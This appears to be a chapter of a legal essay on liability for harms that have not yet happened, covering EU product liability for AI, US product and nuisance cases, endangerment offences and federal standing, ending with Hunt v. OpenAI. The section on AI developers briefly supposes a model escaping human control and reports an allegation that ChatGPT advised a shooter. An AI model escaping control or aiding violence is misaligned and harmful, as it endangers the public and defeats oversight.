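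The European Union's new Directive treats software as a product. Its preamble expressly includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. The preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any recall and the product's ability to learn after it is sold. A recall does not create a presumption of defect. A manufacturer that can still update a product's software stays responsible for defects that updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected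 behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

The preamble also adopts part of the pacemaker ruling. A court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". This seems narrower than the 2015 judgment, under which a *potential* defect in the group was enough. The passage cites life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that need to be especially safe. The rule would be easy to apply to software, since copies of the same version are identical and share any flaw.

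But the Directive still requires damage, and Article 6 limits it to three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Neither a risk nor financial loss on its own is on the list. A family that stops using a dangerous AI assistant before it hurts anyone therefore has no claim under the Directive, even if the defect is clear. The reasoning that helped AOK would not help them, because removing software does not require surgery.

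The Directive does make it easier to prove the rest of the claim. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult. Someone suing over an AI system would not have to explain its inner workings. Defendants can rebut these presumptions. Like the Japanese rule for reactors, the presumptions help to offset the company's greater knowledge, but only for a claimant who has already suffered damage.

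### American products that have not malfunctioned

Most American courts would have started from the opposite position to the EU judges. In *Briehl v. General Motors*, owners of GM vehicles claimed that their anti-lock brakes were defective. According to the trial ruling, reproduced by vLex, they alleged no injury or property damage, but said they had paid more for the vehicles than they were worth and would get less when they sold them. The Eighth Circuit, in an opinion by Melloy (1999), upheld the dismissal because an owner whose brakes have always worked has no damage to sue over, even if other people's brakes have failed.

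Judge Frank Easterbrook gave an economic argument for this rule in 2002, in litigation over Firestone tyres. If the law fully compensates everyone injured by a defective tyre, also paying people whose tyres work properly makes the manufacturer pay too much. Suppose one car in a thousand will have a brake failure that does \$500,000 of harm. Among a million cars, the thousand victims will collect \$500 million. If each of the million owners could also collect \$500 for the risk, the company would pay \$1 billion for \$500 million of harm. As with the chemical leak, the argument holds only if victims can prove the cause and the company is still solvent.

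An owner may also have paid too much for her car. She thought its brakes were safe, and she might have refused to pay the full price if the seller had told her the truth. Some courts therefore allow overpayment claims. In the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal judge in California let owners whose cars had never malfunctioned sue over the lost value. Toyota settled for more than \$1 billion in 2013 and agreed to fit some of the cars with a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

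The Eighth Circuit has distinguished between a product that may become faulty and one that already is. In a 2011 plumbing case, homeowners said their brass pipe fittings had begun to crack as soon as water ran through them, although many had not yet leaked. The court let the case go ahead because, if the homeowners were right, the defect was already present in every house. AOK could not have said the same about its pacemakers, since nobody knew whether their seals had started to decay.

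The closest American parallel to the pacemakers is the Björk-Shiley heart valve. A small metal strut in the valve could break without warning, often killing the patient. Surgeons had implanted more than 80,000 of the valves worldwide before their maker, a subsidiary of Pfizer, withdrew them in 1986. Replacing a valve meant open-heart surgery, which for many patients was more dangerous than leaving it in place. In *Khan v. Shiley* (1990), a California court held that a patient whose valve still worked could not sue for product liability over the risk that it would break, but could sue for fraud. According to Casemine's *Affirmation of Dismissal for Failure to Plead Manifest Damages*, the judges in the brake case relied on *Khan*.

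People with working valves still benefited from a settlement. In *Bowling v. Pfizer* (1992), a federal judge in Ohio approved a deal requiring Pfizer to pay \$75 million for research into detecting weak valves and for replacement surgery, and at least \$80 million for patients' medical and psychological consultations. Patients whose valves later broke, or their families, could claim between \$500,000 and \$2 million.

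This is close to the fund that would have suited the victims of the chemical leak, with some help for people still at risk. But the judge had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, not whether the patients would have won at trial. After *Khan*, many of them would probably have lost.

### Lead paint in California

Public officials have sometimes avoided the injury requirement by suing over a product as a public nuisance, a theory that plaintiffs now also use against AI developers. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing or reducing the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), ten Californian cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier. Lead damages children's brains, and old paint breaks down into flakes and dust that small children swallow. In 2014 a trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries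 and Sherwin-Williams to pay \$1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and make the paint safe.

The California Court of Appeal upheld the companies' liability in November 2017 because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for the insides of homes while knowing it was dangerous to children, which helped create the hazard. Selling the paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough. The court rejected the companies' argument that paint inside private houses could not interfere with a public right, reasoning that housing is a resource on which the whole community depends.

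A house could qualify for the money whether or not a child there had been poisoned. The companies complained that the fund was an award of damages. The judges disagreed, because it paid nobody for past injuries and could be spent only on removing a hazard. Like the payment to Hooper for his undermined hillside, the sum depended on the cost of prevention, not the probability of harm. But lead had already poisoned many children in these cities and counties, so the danger was not purely hypothetical.

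The Court of Appeal also found no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for home interiors after 1950, and it limited the order to houses built before 1951. The trial court then cut the fund to \$409 million. The three companies settled in July 2019 for \$305 million, just over a quarter of the fund's original amount.

Other states have refused to use public nuisance law in this way. Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against lead paint makers in 2008, partly because they no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. Oklahoma's Supreme Court went further in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had ordered the company to pay \$465 million, the estimated cost of one year of the state's much longer plan to tackle opioid addiction. The Supreme Court reversed the order and held that the state's nuisance law does not cover making,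 marketing and selling lawful products.

The Oklahoma judges' reasons would also have defeated the Californian claim. They said that a manufacturer can't control how people use a product after it is sold, and that misuse harms individuals rather than a right the public shares. They also worried that companies could be liable forever for products they had long since stopped selling. Opioids had already killed thousands of people in Oklahoma, so the timing of the harm did not affect the result. A public nuisance claim against a product that hasn't yet hurt anyone may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty of the danger.

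The Californian judges answered the point about control by asking whether the companies had helped to create the hazard. The companies did not need to be able to remove it themselves, because they could pay someone else to do so. This reasoning works for paint on a wall, which a contractor can find and remove at a predictable cost. It is harder to say what would abate an addiction crisis, or when the work would be finished.

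### Stopping a product through a regulator

A regulator can sue without having been injured itself. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a federal court to act against an "imminently hazardous" product, meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The court can order the product seized, or make the company warn the public and offer a recall, repair or refund. The Commission does not have to prove that the product has already hurt someone, though in practice it usually has evidence of injuries. When it used this power against makers of all-terrain vehicles in 1987, accidents had already killed hundreds of riders. The makers settled the following year and agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models.

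The Commission can also proceed more slowly, by holding its own hearing on whether a product is a "substantial product hazard". The product must pose a substantial risk of injury to the public, but the danger need not be imminent. Whether the risk is substantial depends on factors such as the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. While the hearing continues, the Commission can ask a court for a preliminary injunction to stop further sales.

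A different regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, oversees medical devices. It can order a company to stop distributing a device, without first going to court, if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It can later order a recall from hospitals and suppliers, but under the statute it cannot recall devices from individuals, so an American with a suspect pacemaker must decide with her doctor whether to have it removed.

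## The Science Museum prosecution: endangerment as a crime

Unlike a recall, a prosecution can punish whoever created a danger. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its cooling system, although nobody had shown that the bacteria had made anyone ill.

Two cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a serious lung infection caught by breathing in contaminated droplets. A minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, confirms that the museum faced charges after an inspection of its water cooling plant. The prosecution relied on section 3(1) of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health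 or safety.

The museum argued that the prosecution had not established an actual risk to the public. Lord Justice Steyn answered that "risk" in its ordinary meaning includes a possibility of danger. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports the court's view that a narrower reading would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. Under that reading, inspectors would have had to prove where the droplets had drifted and who might have breathed them. But the court did not allow a conviction on mere suspicion. The bacteria were in the towers and nobody doubted that they could kill, so the only uncertainty was their effect on the public.

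### What prosecutors must prove in England

The leading case on section 3 is *R v Chargot* (House of Lords, 2008), which did involve a fatal injury. SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008) identifies the victim as Shaun Riley, who died in January 2003 after his dumper truck overturned on a farm and buried him in its load. The Lords held that prosecutors had to prove only that the employer had exposed someone to a risk, and did not have to identify what it had done wrong. The employer then had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

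Lord Hope said that when nobody has been hurt, prosecutors must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty, because there is no accident to serve as evidence. He also excluded risks that are "trivial or fanciful". His example was the case of a headmaster whose school had left a small boy unsupervised near some playground steps. The boy jumped, injured his head, caught an infection in hospital and died. The Court of Appeal set aside the headmaster's conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk.

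The defence of reasonable practicability resembles the Hand formula but favours safety more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer can omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In Hand's terms, $B$ must be much larger than $P \times L$, not just larger.

Judges have had more trouble deciding whether the employer must have been able to foresee the danger. Lord Justice Dyson (2009), in *EGS Ltd, R. v*, considered the death of a nine-year-old boy crushed by an electric gate after he reached through a gap beside it and pressed the button that opened it. The trial judge had stopped part of the case because he thought the company could not have foreseen the risk. Dyson held that this was the wrong test, because a risk is "a present potential danger" whether or not anyone appreciates it. But Local Government Lawyer's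 *Controlled risks* explains that the Supreme Court then decided in a civil case that foreseeability helps determine whether a factory is safe. In 2011 the Court of Appeal accepted that foreseeability is relevant to prosecutions too. A company therefore has a better defence than Dyson's ruling suggests if its new technology turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody could have predicted.

### Reckless endangerment in America

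American endangerment offences usually require a guilty state of mind. The offence in the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. New York has two versions of the offence, and FindLaw's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* gives the text of the more serious one.

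| Offence | Danger | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3, Health and Safety at Work Act | A risk to health or safety that is not trivial or fanciful | None required | Unlimited fine; two years in prison for an individual |
| Model Penal Code, section 211.2 | Possible danger of death or serious bodily injury | Recklessness | One year in prison |
| New York, section 120.20 (second degree) | Substantial risk of serious physical injury | Recklessness | 364 days in jail |
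| New York, section 120.25 (first degree) | Grave risk of death | Recklessness and depraved indifference to human life | Seven years in prison |

Almost any conduct can count as reckless endangerment in New York, provided it endangers another person. Rendelman Law's *What Is Reckless Endangerment in New York?* lists throwing objects from a building and leaving hazardous conditions on a property as examples. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Evidence Insufficient to Support Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree*, an appeal court reversed the conviction of a man who had fired up to five shots from a street corner, because there was no evidence that anyone was near the line of fire. However, a gunman does not have to aim at anyone. In the New York case *People v Byrd* (2010), the judges pointed out that bullets ricochet and bystanders move.

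Under New York law, a person is reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if ignoring it is a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave (*People v Graham*). No statute puts a percentage on "substantial", and whether a risk is justifiable depends on the reason for taking it. For example, a surgeon can attempt an operation that will probably kill the patient if it is the patient's best hope.

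First-degree endangerment also requires depraved indifference, which means not caring whether other people live or die. In *People v. Feingold* (2006), a man tried to kill himself by filling his flat with gas, which exploded and damaged his neighbours' flats. New York's highest court reduced his conviction to the second-degree offence. He had been reckless about his neighbours' lives, but the trial judge had not found him depravedly indifferent to them.

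### A jammed gun and a hidden cellar

*People v. Davis* (1988) shows how strictly New York requires the danger to be real. In August 1982 the defendant dropped his pistol during a fight in Queens, and it went off when it hit the ground. The empty cartridge stayed in the chamber and jammed the gun. When police chased him, he turned, pointed the gun at the windshield of their car from about 20 feet and pulled the trigger, but it did not fire.

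In *People v. Davis*, New York's highest court held that the defendant had not committed reckless endangerment. Judge Simons wrote that "the risk of injury alone sustains prosecution", but a gun that could not fire had created no risk. The jam would not have been a defence to attempted murder, which depends on what the defendant intended. The dissent argued that another squeeze of the trigger or a knock to the gun could have killed the officers, but the majority called this speculation. In *People v. Chrysler* (1995), the same court distinguished *Davis* from the case of a gun that could have accidentally fired into a victim's temple.

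*Davis* is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of risk. Nobody watching the pistol would have thought the officers were safe. The majority judged the danger by facts that emerged only when someone examined the gun, much as Stephen Perry thought that people without the dangerous gene had never been at risk from a chemical. The Model Penal Code's words "may place" make a conviction easier, and the Code presumes both danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person.

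*People v. Pymm* applied the New York offence to a business. The Pymm Thermometer Corporation made thermometers in Brooklyn, and federal inspectors had warned William and Edward Pymm, who ran it, about mercury poisoning. In 1985 inspectors discovered that the company was also recovering mercury from broken thermometers in a cellar it had hidden from them. Chief Judge Wachtler (1990) describes mercury leaking onto the floor, almost no ventilation, and vapour at nearly five times the permitted level. Vidal Rodriguez, who fed the glass crusher, worked for months without a respirator, then had to share one, and suffered brain damage.

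This prosecution involved an actual injury, but the endangerment charge did not depend on it. Justice Harwood wrote for the lower appeal court in 1989 that the two assault charges concerned Rodriguez, while the endangerment charge concerned the risk to employees of Pymm and a sister company. The jury convicted the two managers and both companies on every count. The trial judge set the verdict aside, partly because he thought federal safety law barred a state prosecution, but both appeal courts disagreed. Harwood added that an employer could be prosecuted for recklessly subjecting its workers to harmful conditions even if it obeyed the federal standards.

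### A developer that predicts a catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also repeats the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 25% chance things go "really, really badly". If a developer believes the risk is this high and continues its work, is it guilty of reckless endangerment?

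The case for an endangerment charge begins with the defendant's awareness of the risk. Prosecutors often struggle to prove awareness, but a defendant's published estimate of the risk, which is rare, would help them do so. New York can hold a company responsible for what its senior managers do or recklessly tolerate, so a chief executive's knowledge would count. The possible harm is also extremely grave. Häggström (2025), a Swedish mathematician, compares releasing a new AI model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. His argument is about ethics, but a driver who made the jump without asking the passengers could plausibly face an endangerment charge even if the car landed safely.

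The taxi driver's 1% comes from a single jump, however, whereas Hubinger's 10% covers a decade of work by every developer. If the risk were constant over the ten years and five companies contributed equally, each company's share per year would be

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{1/10}}{5} \approx 0.2\%$$

With eight billion people alive, that is still about 16 million expected deaths per company each year. But most of the risk probably comes from future systems more capable than today's, so any current model's share could be much smaller. A prosecutor has to charge someone with an act, such as training or releasing a particular model, and prove the risk from that act.

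She must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger exists, which is the hardest part after *Davis*. An estimate of 10% may mostly reflect uncertainty about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all. Axios notes that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. In the Science Museum case, the inspectors had found the bacteria, but a prosecutor who can't show that a model has the abilities and tendencies needed for a catastrophe may be unable to prove that the danger exists. A developer's admission that it feared a catastrophe would be evidence of its state of mind, but wouldn't establish the risk.

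The lack of an identifiable victim is less of a problem than it seems. The man on the street corner escaped conviction because nobody was shown to be near his bullets, but if AI really could kill everyone, it endangers every New Yorker. The defence could more plausibly argue that the catastrophe would depend on other people's choices, such as a terrorist's decision to use a model to design a weapon. That argument is weaker if the model itself escapes control, because the harm would then not depend on a human criminal.

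Developers would also argue that the risk is justifiable because AI could cure diseases, and because less careful competitors would continue if they stopped. Jurors might reject the second argument, as they probably would from a driver who raced because everyone else was racing. The first is harder to dismiss, and few judges would want a jury to weigh an industry's future benefits against the chance of extinction. Governments have also let developers work openly, whereas the Pymms hid their cellar from inspectors. Official tolerance is not a complete defence, as *Pymm* shows, but it makes the conduct harder to call a gross departure from what reasonable people do.

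A first-degree charge would almost certainly fail, because a company that spends heavily on safety research is not indifferent to whether people live. A second-degree charge is more plausible but would probably fail for lack of proof. The English offence would suit a prosecutor better, since it requires no recklessness and the developer would have to prove that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. Under *Chargot*, though, the prosecutor would have to identify a particular risk, and would have a better chance with a specific hazard, such as a model that can help people make a pathogen and whose safeguards the developer knows are faulty.

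### Who has proposed a prosecution

No prosecutor is known to have charged an AI developer over the risk of catastrophe alone. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, separate from the state's civil suit, but it concerned a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, faced charges of killing two people and injuring six, and that Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT gave Ikner advice on weapons, timing and location.

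The legal theory was aiding and abetting. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that under Florida law, someone who helps or counsels a person to commit a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The state demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats of violence. A spokeswoman denied that the company was responsible (Fortune, 2026). Aiding and abetting requires a crime by someone else, so the theory would not reach a developer whose model had only created a danger. Florida does have a minor offence of exposing another person to injury through culpable negligence, even if no injury results, but Uthmeier's announcement did not mention it.

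The endangerment theory has come mainly from people outside the legal profession. *Is it a federal crime in the US to develop AGI*, an internet forum question, asks whether a company that knowingly risked human extinction would break federal law. Reckless endangerment is mostly a state crime, so state law is the better place to look. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer, compares AI development to building a bridge with substandard materials. It concedes that American courts prefer to punish behaviour resembling something that has killed people before, and suggests using deaths linked to chatbots to show such a resemblance.

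*The AI Criminal Mastermind* instead considers a new offence that would make developers strictly liable if their agents cause systemic risks to society, so prosecutors would not have to prove intention or negligence. The paper's model is the law on chemicals that escape into water or air. Strict liability would also remove an awkward feature of recklessness, which makes a company that warns of disaster easier to convict than one that sincerely dismisses the danger. Ramakrishnan, writing about tort law, warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The threat of prison would presumably discourage them more.

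### Why private people cannot enforce these offences

A person who fears an endangerment offence can report it, but usually can't obtain an injunction or damages just because the conduct is criminal. The Health and Safety at Work Act expressly bars private civil claims for breach of section 3. In England, a private prosecutor needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Relatives can ask a judge to review a decision not to prosecute. In *Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive*, reported by Burnton, a bereaved mother did so after the safety regulator refused to prosecute a council and a housing association over her son's death.

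Under the general English rule, a private claimant can get an injunction against a crime only if it threatens their own legal rights or would cause them special damage beyond what the public suffers. The House of Lords gave this rule in *Gouriet v Union of Post Office Workers* (1977). A union had called on its members not to handle mail to South Africa for a week, although a statute made it a crime for postal workers to delay the mail. John Gouriet, a member of the public, sought an injunction after the attorney general refused to support him. The Lords held that he could not enforce the criminal law on the public's behalf.

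American courts generally start from the same position. An injured claimant can use a criminal statute to help show that the defendant was careless, but she still has to prove her injury. A claimant who has not been injured needs a different law that gives her a claim. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) therefore relies on a civil statute against five AI developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is also a civil suit, although it accuses OpenAI of having "endangered the public".

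## TransUnion and Hunt v OpenAI: who may sue over a future harm in US federal court

The rule that a claimant in an American federal court needs standing comes from Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), judges look for three things:

1. an injury that is concrete (real, not abstract), particular to the claimant, and either actual or imminent;
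2. a likelihood that the defendant caused it;
3. a likelihood that a court order would put it right.

Judges check standing before the merits, so a court can dismiss a case without deciding how dangerous the defendant's conduct is. The Ninth Circuit disposed of the collider suit partly for lack of standing.

### "Certainly impending" or a "substantial risk"

In October 1976, Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. He sued for damages and for an injunction barring chokeholds except when an officer faced death or serious injury. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that he could seek damages but not the injunction, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again.

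Justice Marshall, dissenting, counted sixteen people who had died since 1975 after Los Angeles police used chokeholds on them. That is about two deaths a year in a city of three million, or an annual risk of about 1 in 1.5 million for the average resident. More deaths were almost certain if the police carried on, but no one person could show that he would be the next victim. Marshall objected that the city could therefore continue the practice as long as it was willing to pay damages.

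The U.S. Supreme Court used its strictest language on future injury thirty years later, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). In 2008 Congress had made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke to likely targets sued the day the law was enacted. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It rejected the appeals court's standard, under which an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception was enough.

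The majority broke the feared injury into five steps. The government would have to target the claimants' foreign contacts, choose this power over its other methods, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the claimants' own conversations in the process. The majority put no numbers on these steps, but a long chain makes the end result less likely even if every step is probable. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be

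$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

The Wilsonville villagers benefited from the opposite effect, because the waste could have escaped by any one of several routes.

Some of the claimants had also spent money to avoid being overheard, for example by travelling to meet people in person. The majority answered that people "cannot manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money on precautions.

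The majority weakened the test in a footnote to the same opinion, admitting that the Court had not always required literal certainty and had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. It did not have to choose between the two tests because the claimants would have failed both.

The following year an anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio law against false statements in political campaigns. The group planned to criticise candidates in future elections, and someone had already filed a complaint against it under the law. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), all nine justices thought the threat was imminent enough for the group to sue. Justice Thomas wrote that a future injury may suffice if either it is "certainly impending" or there is a substantial risk of it. SCOTUSblog noted that lawyers had been unsure since the surveillance case whether the second,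 more lenient test still applied.

The two phrases could produce very different results for an unlikely disaster. If a dam has a 10% chance of failing this year, its failure is not certain, but the people below it could reasonably say they face a substantial risk. The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for either phrase.

### Wrongly flagged as terrorists

A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit check had matched his name with one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people it had flagged the same way. A jury awarded them \$8 million in statutory damages and \$52 million in punitive damages, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Article III Requires All Class Members To Prove*. That came to about \$7,300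 each.

TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of the 8,185 files to lenders and other businesses during the seven months the case covered. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the people in those files could recover damages for the false alerts. Their injury resembled defamation, which requires a false statement to reach someone else. The alerts about the other 6,332 people had stayed in TransUnion's records.

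The 6,332 class members whose files TransUnion had not sent out argued that they had faced a risk that it would. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely and so has no reason to sue. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that damages address past events, and by the time of the trial a court can see whether the risk materialised.

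An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a judge can't decide standing by looking back at whether the harm occurred. The Court accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may have standing to seek one. A plaintiff must show standing separately for each remedy, as Alston & Bird (2021) point out. Lyons, by contrast, could seek damages for his past injury, but that injury didn't give him standing to seek an injunction.

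The hindsight argument works for a credit file because the seven months were over. It works less well for the residents of Jackson Township. Their exposure to toxic water had ended by the time of their trial, but their cancers might have taken another twenty years to appear, so the court could not use hindsight to determine who would fall ill.

Justice Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. Congress had required credit agencies to take reasonable care over the accuracy of each person's file, and he thought that breaking a duty owed to a particular person was enough of an injury to sue, as it is in trespass. In a separate dissent, Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent out almost 23% of the files in seven months, a rate most people would regard as a substantial risk. She also thought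 the majority had turned standing from a doctrine of judicial modesty into "a tool of judicial aggrandizement" (quoted in Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*).

### Stolen data

Victims of data breaches have tested *TransUnion* most often, because thieves may keep stolen data for years before using it. *Adding Insult to Injury* (Hebert, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2023) argues that standing is especially difficult for victims of privacy harms because such harms can be hard to define. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs*, these victims can claim damages after *TransUnion* only if they show that the risk has materialised or that exposure to it has caused them a separate, concrete harm.

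Several appeals courts have read the second option generously. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), hackers had stolen a former employee's personal and financial details and posted them on the dark web, where criminals trade such data. The Third Circuit let her sue for damages before anyone had misused the data, because she faced a substantial risk of identity theft and was already suffering distress and spending money to protect herself.

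In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit treated the exposure of a woman's Social Security number as a concrete injury in itself, because it resembled the old tort of publicising someone's private affairs. The Fourth Circuit applied the same comparison more strictly in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), allowing only customers whose driving licence numbers had appeared on the dark web to seek damages. The other customers were in much the same position as the people whose files had stayed with TransUnion.

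Spending money on precautions did not help the plaintiffs in the surveillance case. *Clemens* differs because the Third Circuit first found the risk itself serious enough. A family that spends \$20,000 on a shelter because it fears an AI catastrophe would still have to show that the catastrophe is a substantial risk before the spending could count toward standing.

Two news websites sued OpenAI for damages and an injunction, complaining that the company had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing (Hussain and Kahn, 2024, *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc*). She thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce any of the websites' articles, given how much other text it had learned from. Someone who fears what AI will do to society would find it harder to establish standing than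 the websites, which at least owned the articles they feared ChatGPT would copy.

### Hunt's five claims

Tamlyn Hunt is a lawyer in Hawaii who had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI. When his proposals failed, he sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, without a lawyer to represent him. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted a pause and not a permanent ban. OpenAI would have to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures that it had itself endorsed, such as its earlier promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. He made five claims under state law:

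1. *Public nuisance.* OpenAI was interfering with public rights by releasing ever more capable systems without adequate safeguards.
2. *Public trust.* Hawaii's constitution requires the protection of natural resources for the public, and Hunt wanted to extend this duty to the dangers of AI.
3. *Defective design.* ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect.
4. *Failure to warn.* OpenAI had not told users enough about risks such as misinformation and deceptive behaviour by its models.
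5. *Negligent design.* The company had put its commercial interests ahead of safety.

On 17 September 2025 Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). She rejected the public trust claim for good because the public trust duty falls on the state government and OpenAI is a private company. She dismissed the other four claims for lack of standing but let Hunt try again.

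Her first reason was that the feared harms were too speculative. Hunt had written that professional jobs "could face significant disruption", that tourism faced "potential disruption", and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture. She italicised the conditional words and concluded that none of these harms was certainly impending. She did not mention the alternative test of a substantial risk, which the Supreme Court had accepted in the Ohio case. This probably did not affect the result, because Hunt's examples were too vague to pass either test.

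Conditional wording alone is a poor reason to reject a claim about the future, since an honest engineer would also say that a weak dam "could" fail. Hunt's problem was that he had not explained how likely the harms were or how they would come about. If he had only replaced "could" with "will", the judge could have ignored the change, because she had to accept his factual allegations but not his bare conclusions.

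The judge also found no injury to Hunt personally. He had described dangers to Hawaii's economy, culture and elections, but not how they would affect him differently from other residents. He argued that his expertise in AI safety and years of advocacy were enough for standing under Hawaiian cases, but the judge answered that federal courts are stricter. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar argument from a man who claimed standing based on his "computer expertise".

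In April 2026 a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend had much more success. A California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep his ChatGPT account locked for more than three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The woman said he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. Federal standing rules did not apply in that court, but she could probably have met them, because she could name the person who threatened her and explain why he might act soon.

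Judge Otake's last reason was that an order would not solve the problem, because other companies with comparable systems could continue to operate in Hawaii even if OpenAI left. She did not decide whether the case raised a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. OpenAI argued that it did, because Hunt was raising "general policy grievances" (MLex, *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025).

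Hunt filed a new complaint in October 2025 and asked for an injunction again. On 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that OpenAI repeated its main objections, arguing that possible future harms to Hawaii were not an injury to Hunt and that barring one company would not prevent them. The outcome of this second attempt is unclear.

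The same court was equally strict with the federal government, which sued Hawaii in April 2025 to stop it from suing fossil fuel companies over climate change. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) permanently ended the case. According to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *News Release 2026-17* (2026), the federal government made only hypothetical allegations that it would be harmed if the companies had to pay.

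### "Not a town hall meeting"

Judge Otake quoted an earlier ruling, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal judge accepted that AI might raise "grave concerns for society" but added that the claimants had come to "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

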